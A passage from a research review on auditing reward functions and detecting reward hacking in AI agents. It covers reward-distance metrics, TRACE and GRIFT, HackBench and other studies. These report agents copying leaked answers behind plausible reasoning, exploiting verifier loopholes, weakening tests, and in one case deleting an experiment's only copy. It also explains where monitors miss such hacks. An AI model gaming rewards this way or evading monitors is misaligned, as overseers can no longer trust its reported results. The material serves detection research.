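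EPIC's random pairs of states cause another difficulty, because many of them are impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. A learned reward has never seen such a transition, so its output there may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the environment:

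$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

In DARD, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. On a robot-arm task, agents trained on a reward fitted directly to known step rewards had an average return of 82.3, while agents trained on a reward learned from preferences averaged 32.8. EPIC gave the preference-learned reward a slightly smaller distance from the true reward (0.165) than the fitted one (0.182). DARD ordered them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-learned reward and 0.050 for the fitted one. However, DARD needs a good model of the environment, and it becomes sensitive to noise where all the possible next steps earn nearly the same reward.

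Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that cancel shaping and one further difference that cannot affect behaviour, namely how an action's reward is spread over its possible next states when the average stays the same. Their main version uses

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

for some fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. This is the advantage of action a in state s. The method then rescales the result and measures the distance between the two rewards.

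Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst possible policies. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret, a guarantee they prove EPIC lacks. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random 32-state environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version with the same final steps. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In a robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards as expected.

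All three distances compare one reward with another, and they can show that the first is wrong only if the second is trusted. Simulators have a trusted reward, but developers of coding agents usually don't. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another and putting more trust in large groups that agree, but rewards trained on similar data may share a fault.

Each method also averages over transitions, so its result does not show where two rewards differ. One could instead keep STARC's advantage for each transition and look for the largest gaps between the two rewards. At the edit to the test file, for example, a trusted reward should give a negative advantage, while the faulty reward might give a positive one. If a reward scores only finished transcripts, estimating these advantages would again require reruns.

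## Have step-level readings exposed faults that episode scores hid?

Tien and colleagues examined the learned reward at single steps and found out why their robot arm had learned to spin, but only after the trained agent had misbehaved. It would be more useful to find a fault within an episode before any whole-episode score reveals it. A few experiments have done this or come close, mostly in small games and short reasoning problems.

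### A reward that depended on whether the goal was visible

The earliest example is the grid-world reward that Michaud and colleagues examined in 2020, in what they believed was the first use of neural-network interpretability methods on reward functions. They trained a network to predict the true reward for each recorded move of an expert agent. This is about the easiest way to learn a reward, because the network never has to infer step rewards from preferences or episode totals.

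The network's input was a pair of images, one of the state s before a move and one of the state s′ after it. The environment's own rule needs both, because it checks whether the agent in s′ is standing on a goal that was visible in s. The researchers calculated the gradient

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial (s,s')}$$

which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the reward. Plotted over the images, this gives a saliency map. The gradient was far larger for the pixels of s′ than for those of s, so the network couldn't have been following the environment's rule. The researchers guessed that it was only checking whether any goal remained visible in s′, and tested this by feeding it transitions they had drawn by hand.

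| Hand-made transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Strongly negative |

On ordinary transitions, the learned reward closely matched the true one. The returns of ordinary episodes would have matched too, so comparing them could not have exposed the fault, but examining single steps did. However, the network already gave a reward for each step, so the method did not have to divide an episode's total among its steps. It showed which part of an observation the reward depended on.

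The fault also made almost no difference to training, even in the world with two goals. The learned reward there was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a goal therefore still raised the reward, so the agent probably had the same incentive despite the different reward values.

The Atari results show the same gap between a reward's outputs and an agent's behaviour. The learned reward for Seaquest relied on the score display. The one for Breakout relied on the ball, because Breakout updates its score display one step after giving the reward, too late to help a network predict it. When Michaud and colleagues hid the display, the Breakout reward's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest reward's outputs became much noisier, as the saliency maps had suggested. They also trained agents under each condition and measured the true return.

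| Game | Score display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The noisy Seaquest reward did better by this measure than the Breakout reward that looked sound. These figures are rough, since even the agents trained on the true reward did much worse with the display hidden. But they are no evidence that the fault in the saliency map was what limited the agent.

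Saliency maps treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes every output but not the agent's behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states might barely change the outputs, yet change where the agent goes. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They also warn that the methods may miss a fault, so a map that looks fine could falsely reassure. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, which later work uses to divide a score among steps, performed poorly in Michaud and colleagues' setting.

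Guesses about larger models still need to be tested with altered inputs. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library that splits a language reward model's score among the parts of its network, according to how much each part contributes in the direction of the scoring head's weights. In two production reward models, these contributions did not predict which parts had a causal effect on the score.

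### When the reward already scores every step

Process reward models score each step, so an auditor can look for faults without an attribution method. A high score on a wrong step shows where the reward model failed to penalize an error. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find features in the reward model that differ between reward-hacking steps and normal ones.

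That only works if someone checks the step, because a high score looks the same on a good step and a bad one. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made controlled edits to mathematics solutions and measured how the scores of two process reward models changed. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. Damaging the logic had less consistent effects:

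- When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, the Skywork model typically lowered its score by about 0.8. The Qwen model mostly left it unchanged.
- When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model lowered some scores by a full point but left many others almost the same. The Skywork model's penalties were weaker overall.

They then trained language models on competition problems using only these rewards. The rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. About 43% of the gain in reward came from changes in style. The Skywork model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the Qwen model encouraged very short answers that avoided mistakes by containing almost nothing.

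The Qwen model's score for a solution is the lowest of its step scores, so an average above 0.9 means that even the worst step of a typical solution scored highly. Checking the final answers exposed the fault that these step scores hid. This check is easy in mathematics because it only requires an answer key.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A final score can't distinguish honest work from dishonest work when both earn full marks. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, using models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model can copy a leaked answer and still produce reasoning that looks like an honest attempt. The researchers assume that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task, so a model that uses one should be able to earn the reward before it has finished reasoning.

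Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning of a finished response at a series of points.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
3. Estimate the expected reward. In mathematics this is the average over five sampled answers. In programming it is the share of tests that one answer passes, or 1 if the answer exploits a loophole in the verifier.
4. Plot the expected reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

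With p as the share of the reasoning kept and R̂ as the reward used in training, the area is

$$A=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}\mid p]\,dp$$

An average over evenly spaced cuts approximates it. In this invented example, both responses end with a reward of 1:

| Reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Response using a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

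The curve is a running score, so it is closely related to prefix differences. Let F₀ be the expected reward with no reasoning at all, and h_t the change in expected reward at cut t. With T evenly spaced cuts, the average is

$$F_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{T-t+1}{T}\,h_t$$

Earlier gains therefore count for more. If the leaked answer in the example already gives an expected reward of 0.8 before any reasoning, that 0.8 belongs to F₀, which prefix differences assign to no step. An auditor who looked only at the steps' credits would think hardly any step mattered and would miss the warning sign, which is the high starting value.

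TRACE also needs a threshold above which a response counts as hacked, and uses the average area for the model before reinforcement learning. This assumes that the original model does not yet exploit anything. If it already used a loophole, the threshold would be too high. Training should help a model solve harder problems, which need more reasoning, so an area above the original average is suspicious. But training can also make a model keep writing after it has found the answer, which raises the area for honest responses.

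### Planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes and trained small language models until they earned more reward than models trained without them.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as if it were the problem's ID number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Programming | The solution appears with an instruction not to use it, and to admit to cheating if it does | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

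They labelled the responses by removing or changing the loophole. If a response succeeded with the correct hint but failed with a wrong one, they counted it as hacked. For the verifier loopholes, they rescored the response with a correct verifier.

In one test, the researchers gave the same prompts to models trained with and without a loophole and kept only the responses that earned a reward of 1, so the final reward could not distinguish hacked responses from honest ones. TRACE outperformed monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning and judge whether it is genuine. Across the study, the researchers reported gains of more than 65% over a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics and more than 30% over a 32-billion-parameter monitor in programming.

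Another test used a single 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to exploit prompts. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only part of the training data contained a loophole, TRACE's F1 in mathematics quickly rose above 0.8 and stayed higher than the monitor's.

The monitors mostly looked for logical errors, which some exploits don't produce. With the verifier that accepted negative numbers, for example, a model could reason normally and put a minus sign before the final answer. TRACE detected this because the forced early answers were negative too. Reasoning length did not distinguish models that exploited a loophole from models that didn't.

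The labels came from comparing final results with and without the loophole. Once someone knows what the loophole is, this whole-episode comparison is enough to label the responses, and TRACE adds little. TRACE's advantage is that it can flag responses before anyone has identified the loophole.

The researchers tested this use by sorting responses into two groups by TRACE score and asking a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the leaked ID numbers, which it failed to do when the responses were grouped by a monitor's labels. However, the researchers had already told it in the prompt that hacked cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The result shows that TRACE separated the responses well, but it is weak evidence that the procedure can find an unknown loophole.

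All the faults were in prompts or programmed rewards, not learned rewards, and the tasks were short. TRACE could use a learned reward to score the forced answers, but it would measure how early the policy can satisfy that reward. A reward model that overrates polite answers might give a high score from the first cut onwards, even if the policy uses no hidden shortcut. The coding agent that weakened a test poses the opposite problem, because its shortcut can't raise the score until it has read the issue and edited files.

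### A second test of TRACE

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) retested TRACE on the prompt loopholes in mathematics and programming, and added multiple-choice logic questions, on which a model can earn the reward by guessing. One of the researchers had also worked on the original TRACE study.

TRACE reached an F1 of about 60% in both programming and logic, while a text monitor reached 10% in programming and 40% in logic. Early in mathematics training, the monitor reached at most 43% and TRACE at most 53%, far below the nearly perfect mathematics result in the first study. That study started measuring only after the model using the loophole had overtaken the honest one, so TRACE may work best once exploitation is already common.

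Their own method, GRIFT, did better, with an F1 of about 80% in programming and logic. It calculates how training on a response would change selected parts of the model, compresses the result into a single list of numbers, and sorts the responses into two groups. A reviewer (in the experiments, a strong language model) then reads 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacking. TRACE does not need this review, so the comparison is slightly uneven. But GRIFT produces only one list for each whole response, so its success suggests that the model's internal calculations can reveal a hidden exploit without a value for each step.

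The researchers also used each method to filter out hacked responses before further training. The table gives the share of problems that the resulting models solved without relying on the leaked answer.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before filtering | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random selection of correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Filtered with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
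| Filtered with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

TRACE helped in mathematics but did no better than random selection in programming, where both left the model worse than it started.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) gives a clearer example of token-level readings catching what a response-level check missed. Its monitor uses a language model's internal states to label each token as hacking or not. The monitor flagged 14 responses that response-level rules had labelled as honest, and a language-model judge found reasoning related to an exploit in ten of them. In one response, the model settled on an exploit but the response ended before it submitted any code, so the checker had nothing to inspect. The same judge also helped label the study's tokens, so its agreement with the monitor is not fully independent. Like TRACE, the monitor examines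 the model that writes the responses, not the reward that scores them.

### Committing to an answer early

TRACE needs a reward to score each forced answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, remove this requirement by comparing the forced answers with the model's own final answer. After the first t tokens of reasoning, c(t) is the share of five forced answers that match it. With T tokens in total, the main measure is how much of the reasoning passes before at least four of the five agree:

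$$\tau_{\text{first}}(0.8)=\min\{t/T : c(t)\ge 0.8\}$$

The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 school mathematics problems, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The median response committed to an answer after 72.7% of its reasoning without the hint, and after 3.2% with it. The response without the hint committed later in 43 of the 50 pairs. When one response of each kind is picked at random, the measure places the hinted response's commitment earlier about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. This rose to 93% on the 40 problems where the model answered correctly both times, so the measure was not just detecting wrong answers.

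The researchers first expected honest reasoning to show more backtracking, with agreement falling as the model revised its guesses. This measure did barely better than chance (52%). The honest responses differed by staying uncertain for longer.

The hint remained in the prompt when the model gave its early answers, so the model could read the answer there. The result shows that the model could use a shortcut immediately, but not that its later reasoning was only for appearance. The model can also commit to an answer early on easy problems without any hint, and when it failed to use the hint, its responses often looked like honest ones.

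Shen and colleagues therefore treat early commitment as grounds for suspicion, not as proof of hacking. Their best threshold classified 89% of responses correctly in a set where half had the hint. If the measure were equally accurate for shortcut and honest responses, and only 20 of 1,000 responses used a shortcut, it would flag about 18 of those 20 and about 108 honest ones. That shortlist could still be useful to a reviewer, but producing it can require dozens of forced answers per response.

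### Comparing an episode with a nearby alternative

Unlike TRACE, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) examines a learned reward directly. The method takes part of an episode, returns to the state where that part began, and has the agent act differently from there. It then shows a person both fragments, with the average learned reward per step for each. If a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving towards the next lane, the person might guess that the reward discourages swerving.

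Many alternatives are possible, so the method scores them on six criteria. A pair scores higher if it is short, differs greatly in reward but little in behaviour, and starts where the choice of action matters. The score is also higher if the explanations are varied and if an agent trained on the reward would be likely to produce the alternative. The researchers compared three ways of generating alternatives: a tree search, random actions, and a method that deviates from the episode for three steps and then follows the agent's policy.

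The study tested these explanation methods on one reward, learned from demonstrations in a 75-step grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of human users, it trained a neural network on 800 explanations and measured how well the network predicted the learned reward for unseen fragments. Explanations from the tree search worked best and random ones worst, but no correlation between the predictions and the actual rewards exceeded 0.60.

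A correlation of 0.60 accounts for about 36% of the variation, so the network missed much of what determined the reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including too few examples and details lost when they summarised each fragment with 46 features. The learned reward was also noisy, and often gave different values to situations that looked alike. This inconsistency may itself be a fault, but the study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone find faults. Accurate predictions would not necessarily reveal a bad reward either, since a network could learn to reproduce one perfectly.

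### No direct contest

No published experiment appears to have tested step attribution against whole-episode comparison on the same faulty learned reward to see which exposes more faults. TRACE was compared mainly with monitors that also read the reasoning, and the counterfactual explanations were compared only with one another.

The closest comparison is a 2025 user study by Muslimani and colleagues, who asked people to choose between reward functions. Participants saw only the functions in one condition, and in another they also saw each function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely it agrees with a person's ranking of whole episodes. With the functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than chance at choosing the ones that led to better policies, and 64% liked this condition least. They complained that it was tedious and made them rely on intuition. One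 participant said the alignment information also showed which episodes a function did and did not rank as intended.

This favours whole-episode evidence over reading a reward function unaided. But the participants had no step-by-step breakdown of an episode's score, and having one might have made the functions easier to understand.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used only feedback on complete episodes, although their repair method could have supported a comparison with feedback on fragments. They argue that simulated preferences between fragments should follow regret, which was too difficult to calculate in their tasks. They acknowledge that using complete episodes makes it harder to learn which steps deserve credit. Their results therefore show that whole-episode feedback can repair a faulty reward, but they do not show whether feedback on fragments could do so with fewer judgements.

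## What does the evidence from long agent tasks show?

Most of the experiments so far used small games or short reasoning problems, which have few steps to search. In software and research tasks that take an agent hours, the step that matters can be one command among hundreds. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents exploit their rewards in such tasks, when they do it, and how well language models can later find the step where it happened.

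### One command among hundreds

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, a collection of 169 episodes in which an agent doing machine-learning research hacks its reward. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2 and worked on 13 tasks, and a verifier computed the reward at the end.

Natural examples were hard to collect. Agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types. GPT-5.6 Sol screened transcripts for candidates and people checked them, which produced 41 episodes. The researchers made the other 128 in three stages:

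1. They took a real episode.
2. GLM-5.2 inserted commands that carried out a chosen type of hack.
3. GLM-5.2 rewrote any later output that those commands would have changed, and left the rest alone.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then checked whether the inserted commands were reward hacking and whether the later outputs were consistent with them. People settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

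The median episode contains 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one hacking command. Some episodes contain many more, up to 383.

The monitor here is a language model that reads the whole transcript and lists the numbers of the commands it considers hacks. Precision is the share of listed commands that are hacks, recall is the share of hacks that are listed, and F1 combines the two. If the only hack is command 150, a monitor that lists 150 and 151 has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. A monitor that lists only 151 scores zero, even though it missed by one command. The table shows averages over the 169 episodes for four of the eight monitors.

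| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 37.4 | 33.0 |

GLM-5.2 came last even though it had written the inserted hacks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had checked those hacks, scored only 52.47 and 50.90 as monitors. Recognising a hack that someone points out seems to be much easier than finding it in a long transcript.

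Every HackBench episode contains a hack, so the precision figures cover false alarms only within hacked episodes. The benchmark doesn't penalise a monitor for always flagging the most suspicious command, though such a monitor would raise a false alarm in every episode without a hack. Three quarters of the hacks in HackBench were inserted. These may be easier to find than natural ones because they aren't part of the agent's own plan, or harder because the model wrote them to be covert.

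### When agents exploit their rewards

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) found that exploits don't cluster at the start or end of an episode, which would have given auditors a place to look first. The researchers selected 456 episodes from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks, and three annotators reviewed each episode. They found reward hacking in 314 episodes (69%), with 419 separate exploits in total. The 69% does not estimate how often agents hack in general, because the episodes were selected and include exploits that people had deliberately elicited.

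The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the episode, and the median first success came at 76%. In an episode of 264 commands, those points would be around commands 158 and 201. Agents usually did legitimate work first, though some began exploring possible weaknesses early.

Exploits often involve more than one step. In 110 of the 419 cases, the weakness that started the exploit differed from the one that eventually affected the score, and in 106 of those the two weaknesses belonged to different classes. The coding agent that weakened a test and then reran the tests is a simple two-step example. When a monitor or an attribution method must pick the single step responsible for an exploit, more than one answer can therefore be reasonable.

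The transcript may also leave out the evidence needed to tell whether an exploit worked. Zheng and colleagues tested a system that also had records from the evaluation machinery, such as what the verifier received and where the score came from. It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 96% of its verdicts were right. A language model that had only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. But 84 of the 144 runs were honest, so always answering "honest" would have been right 58% of the time. The language model's low accuracy is therefore probably due to poor detection as well as missing evidence.

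A reward model that scores transcripts lacks the same evidence. If a hack leaves no trace in the transcript, the model cannot penalise it, and no method of dividing the model's score across steps can put a penalty at the right one.

### Exploits that fail and rewards that mislead

An agent can attempt an exploit even when the reward is not faulty. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 very long programming tasks, five times each. The 1,300 episodes used an average of 27.2 million tokens each, mostly because the software resends the earlier transcript with every model call. A language model then read each episode's transcript and verifier output and gave the episode a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had taken some step towards an exploit, and 0.85 or more meant its submitted work contained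 one.

Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of episodes and submitted one in 10.2% (132 episodes). None of the 132 earned a reward. The rates varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 52 of its 200 episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 of 200, and Claude Opus 4.7 in one of 200.

Desai and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because an exploit can leave no trace. Their finding that no exploit earned a reward is also uncertain, because they would have counted an exploit that fooled both the verifier and the judge as an honest success. The reward did work as intended on the exploits they identified. A monitor that flagged those steps would have correctly described the agent's behaviour, but the flags would not have been evidence of a misspecified reward for an auditor to act on.

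*SpecBench* found the opposite problem, in which high scores overstated the quality of the work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features and added no new requirements. The measure is the gap

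$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each s is the share of tests that the finished program passes.

Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The fitted trend had an R² of 0.21, so size is only a rough guide to the gap.

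The researchers call this gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. Most often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. The visible tests are still a misspecified reward, because they give high scores to programs that don't do what the designers wanted. These failures are also hard to assign to a step, because the fault lies in something the agent didn't do, such as connecting two sound components.

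Adding visible tests for combinations of features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on a compiler task. A longer search for better programs did not reliably help either. A better test of the finished program exposed the fault in every case, with no information about individual steps.

### Finding the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reading revealed unsafe actions that final scores had hidden. They analysed 2,518 episodes of software engineering, terminal use and scientific data analysis. In a safety audit, language models read the full episodes and found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task and three quarters of them irreversible. Some occurred in episodes that the verifier had passed. In one, the agent deleted the only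 copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space.

This is good evidence that a passing result can hide a harmful step, though the two models used for the audit disagreed about how common such steps were. However, the comparison was with pass-or-fail verdicts. A person ranking complete episodes might also have noticed the deletion and ranked the episode lower.

The researchers also measured how well models find ordinary mistakes. In each episode, annotators marked the first step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and that led away from a solution. These labels show which steps the annotators disapproved of, not how much those steps affected the outcome. Six general-purpose models then tried to find the same step in 1,423 of the episodes.

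Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best exact result on failed software episodes, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 had the best on terminal episodes, at 32.3%. Allowing an error of up to three steps raised the best results to 48.7% and 54.2%. On the scientific tasks, which averaged only 10 steps, the best exact result was 63.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better.

This benchmark includes correct episodes, so it also measures false alarms, which HackBench does not. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software episodes, but 39% of the episodes it flagged were correct. Its F1 for detecting failure was 69.9%, the best of the six. Since 306 of the 600 software episodes had failed, flagging every episode would have given an F1 of 67.5%. On terminal tasks, the best F1 was 88.2%, also only slightly above the 85.7% from flagging every episode.

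In about 43% of failed episodes, the problem built up gradually, with no identifiable first mistake. Where there was a clear mistake, others tended to follow. In terminal tasks, a step was wrong 58.1% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 5.3% after a correct one. A method that blames each bad step separately could therefore spread the blame over many later errors that resulted from the first.

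### Training a model to mark faulty steps

Rahman and colleagues used their labels to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that marks each step as correct or incorrect. For each training episode, a larger model received the human labels and wrote an explanation that agreed with them. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations, then improved on its own through reinforcement learning.

The reward for this second stage needed care. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout leaves unflagged and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Their average would be an obvious reward, but marking every step correct gives R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, so Scout could earn 0.5 without finding a single mistake. A model that gets half of each kind right also earns 0.5. The researchers used the product instead, which gives 0 to the first model and 0.25 to the second. For a failed episode the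 full reward was

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{overall verdict correct}]$$

where the last term is 1 if Scout correctly says that the episode contains a mistake. Without it, Scout would earn nothing until it had found at least one of the actual mistakes.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose models. Scout also helped choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, keeping the attempt that Scout rated highest solved 90.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the attempt and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On scientific tasks, which Scout had never trained on, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

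The gain on SWE-bench, a software-engineering benchmark, was less convincing. Success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in a single attempt, and selection by Gemini 3.0 Flash gave 77.4%.

These gains are also limited evidence for step-level judgement, because the researchers chose among attempts using Scout's estimate of the probability that the whole episode was correct. Learning to mark steps may have improved that estimate, but the comparison with general-purpose models cannot separate this effect from the benefit of training on episodes of the same kind. A comparison with a model trained on the same episodes using only pass-or-fail labels would have been more informative.

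### Verifiers in place of learned rewards

None of these studies divides a learned reward among steps. The agents' rewards came almost entirely from verifiers. The main exception is four SWE-Marathon tasks, where an AI agent also judged the finished product's interface. The HackBench monitors and the models that looked for first mistakes were language-model judges that assessed transcripts and did not examine a reward model.

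Even if a monitor found every hack in HackBench, its results would not show whether a particular reward model rewards them. An attribution method could correctly show that a reward model gives credit to a hack, including one that no monitor would detect.

The figures give a sense of how hard it would be to audit long episodes. An auditor has to judge whether each highly rewarded step deserved its reward. If the auditor is a language model, its errors could easily outnumber the real faults, because most steps are sound.

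### Step credit as a training signal

Developers mostly want step credit for training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, obtain it by asking a commercial model, for each step, whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The model answers with a probability p. Their method, DM-PRM, turns this into the credit

$$c = \frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

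where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all steps in a group of attempts at the same task. It then adds the credit, multiplied by a weight, to the advantage that an existing training method has calculated.

The experiments used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's simulated shopping. The table gives the share of tasks the model solved without and with the added credit. GraphGPO, like GiGPO, compares what happened after different attempts reached the same state.

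| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

GRPO gained most because it had no step-level signal of its own. At the start of training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. Such groups give GRPO no training signal about the task, but the step credit still distinguishes useful moves from pointless ones.

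*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no extra model. Its method, GACA, mixes GRPO's credit for the whole episode with GiGPO's credit for the step. The weight on the step credit is

$$\lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\;1\}$$

Here c_t measures how improbable the agent's response at step t was under its own policy, relative to the average for the episode. An average response has c_t = 1, so its step credit gets a weight of 0.75. The idea is that an agent tends to be less predictable where it has a real choice, and that the choice of action matters most there.

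GACA reached 96.88% on ALFWorld and 80.99% on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 98.18% and 83.59% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one ALFWorld model of each size, reported its best checkpoint and took the rival methods' figures from other papers. Small leads over those methods are therefore weak evidence that GACA is better.

The comparisons within the study are more useful. The best fixed mixture reached 93.05% on ALFWorld. Randomly shuffling the values of c_t among the steps of each episode reduced success to 88.54%, so it mattered which steps received more step-level credit. But c_t depends only on the agent's own probabilities, so it can help direct training without containing any information about whether a step was good or whether its reward was sound.

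### When the agent exploits the step credit

Unlike potential shaping, DM-PRM's credit can change which policies are best. It gives the agent a second objective, which can have faults of its own. Fan and colleagues showed this by replacing the model's answers with a rule. The rule scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The table shows ALFWorld success after 60 rounds of training.

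| Credit added to GRPO | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Model's answers | 72.1% | 82.9% |

The rule helped at first, and the agent soon stopped taking actions that had no effect. But it increasingly looked around, checked what it was carrying and examined objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. Success fell to 7.6%, close to the untrained model's 4.8%. When the model assigned credit instead, the same kinds of action fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

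Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance. The change in the agent's behaviour still supports the researchers' explanation, because the actions that became more common were ones the rule rewarded for no good reason.

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even from sensible step scores if the training method compares them with the wrong average. An untrained WebShop agent often buys the wrong product, so purchases get low scores and searches get high ones. Suppose purchases average 0.2, the average for all steps is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A typical purchase then gets a credit of −1.2, and even a fairly good one, scoring 0.6, gets only +0.4. In the real experiment, the agent learned to browse more and buy less.

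Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step with others of the same kind. In the example, the good purchase would now get (0.6 − 0.2)/0.25 = +1.6, and purchases as a group would average zero. They also point out that the problem can be spotted before training begins by checking the average score for each kind of action. In ALFWorld, every kind of action needed to complete a task scored above average, but in WebShop, selecting options and buying scored below average. Step values revealed this fault in advance, but it was in the added step credit, not in the reward for the whole episode.

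### Why higher success does not validate the reward

ALFWorld and WebShop have verifiers that check whether the agent completed the task, and these studies assume the verifiers are correct. A rise in success therefore shows that the agent got better at satisfying them. The verifiers also exposed the faulty rule, whose own scores would have made the agent seem to improve as it wasted more and more steps.

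With a learned reward, there may be no trusted check. Better credit assignment would then help the agent learn whatever behaviour earns a high reward, whether or not the designers wanted it. In one SpecBench run, an early version of a compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version exploited the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the later version because it had the higher visible score.

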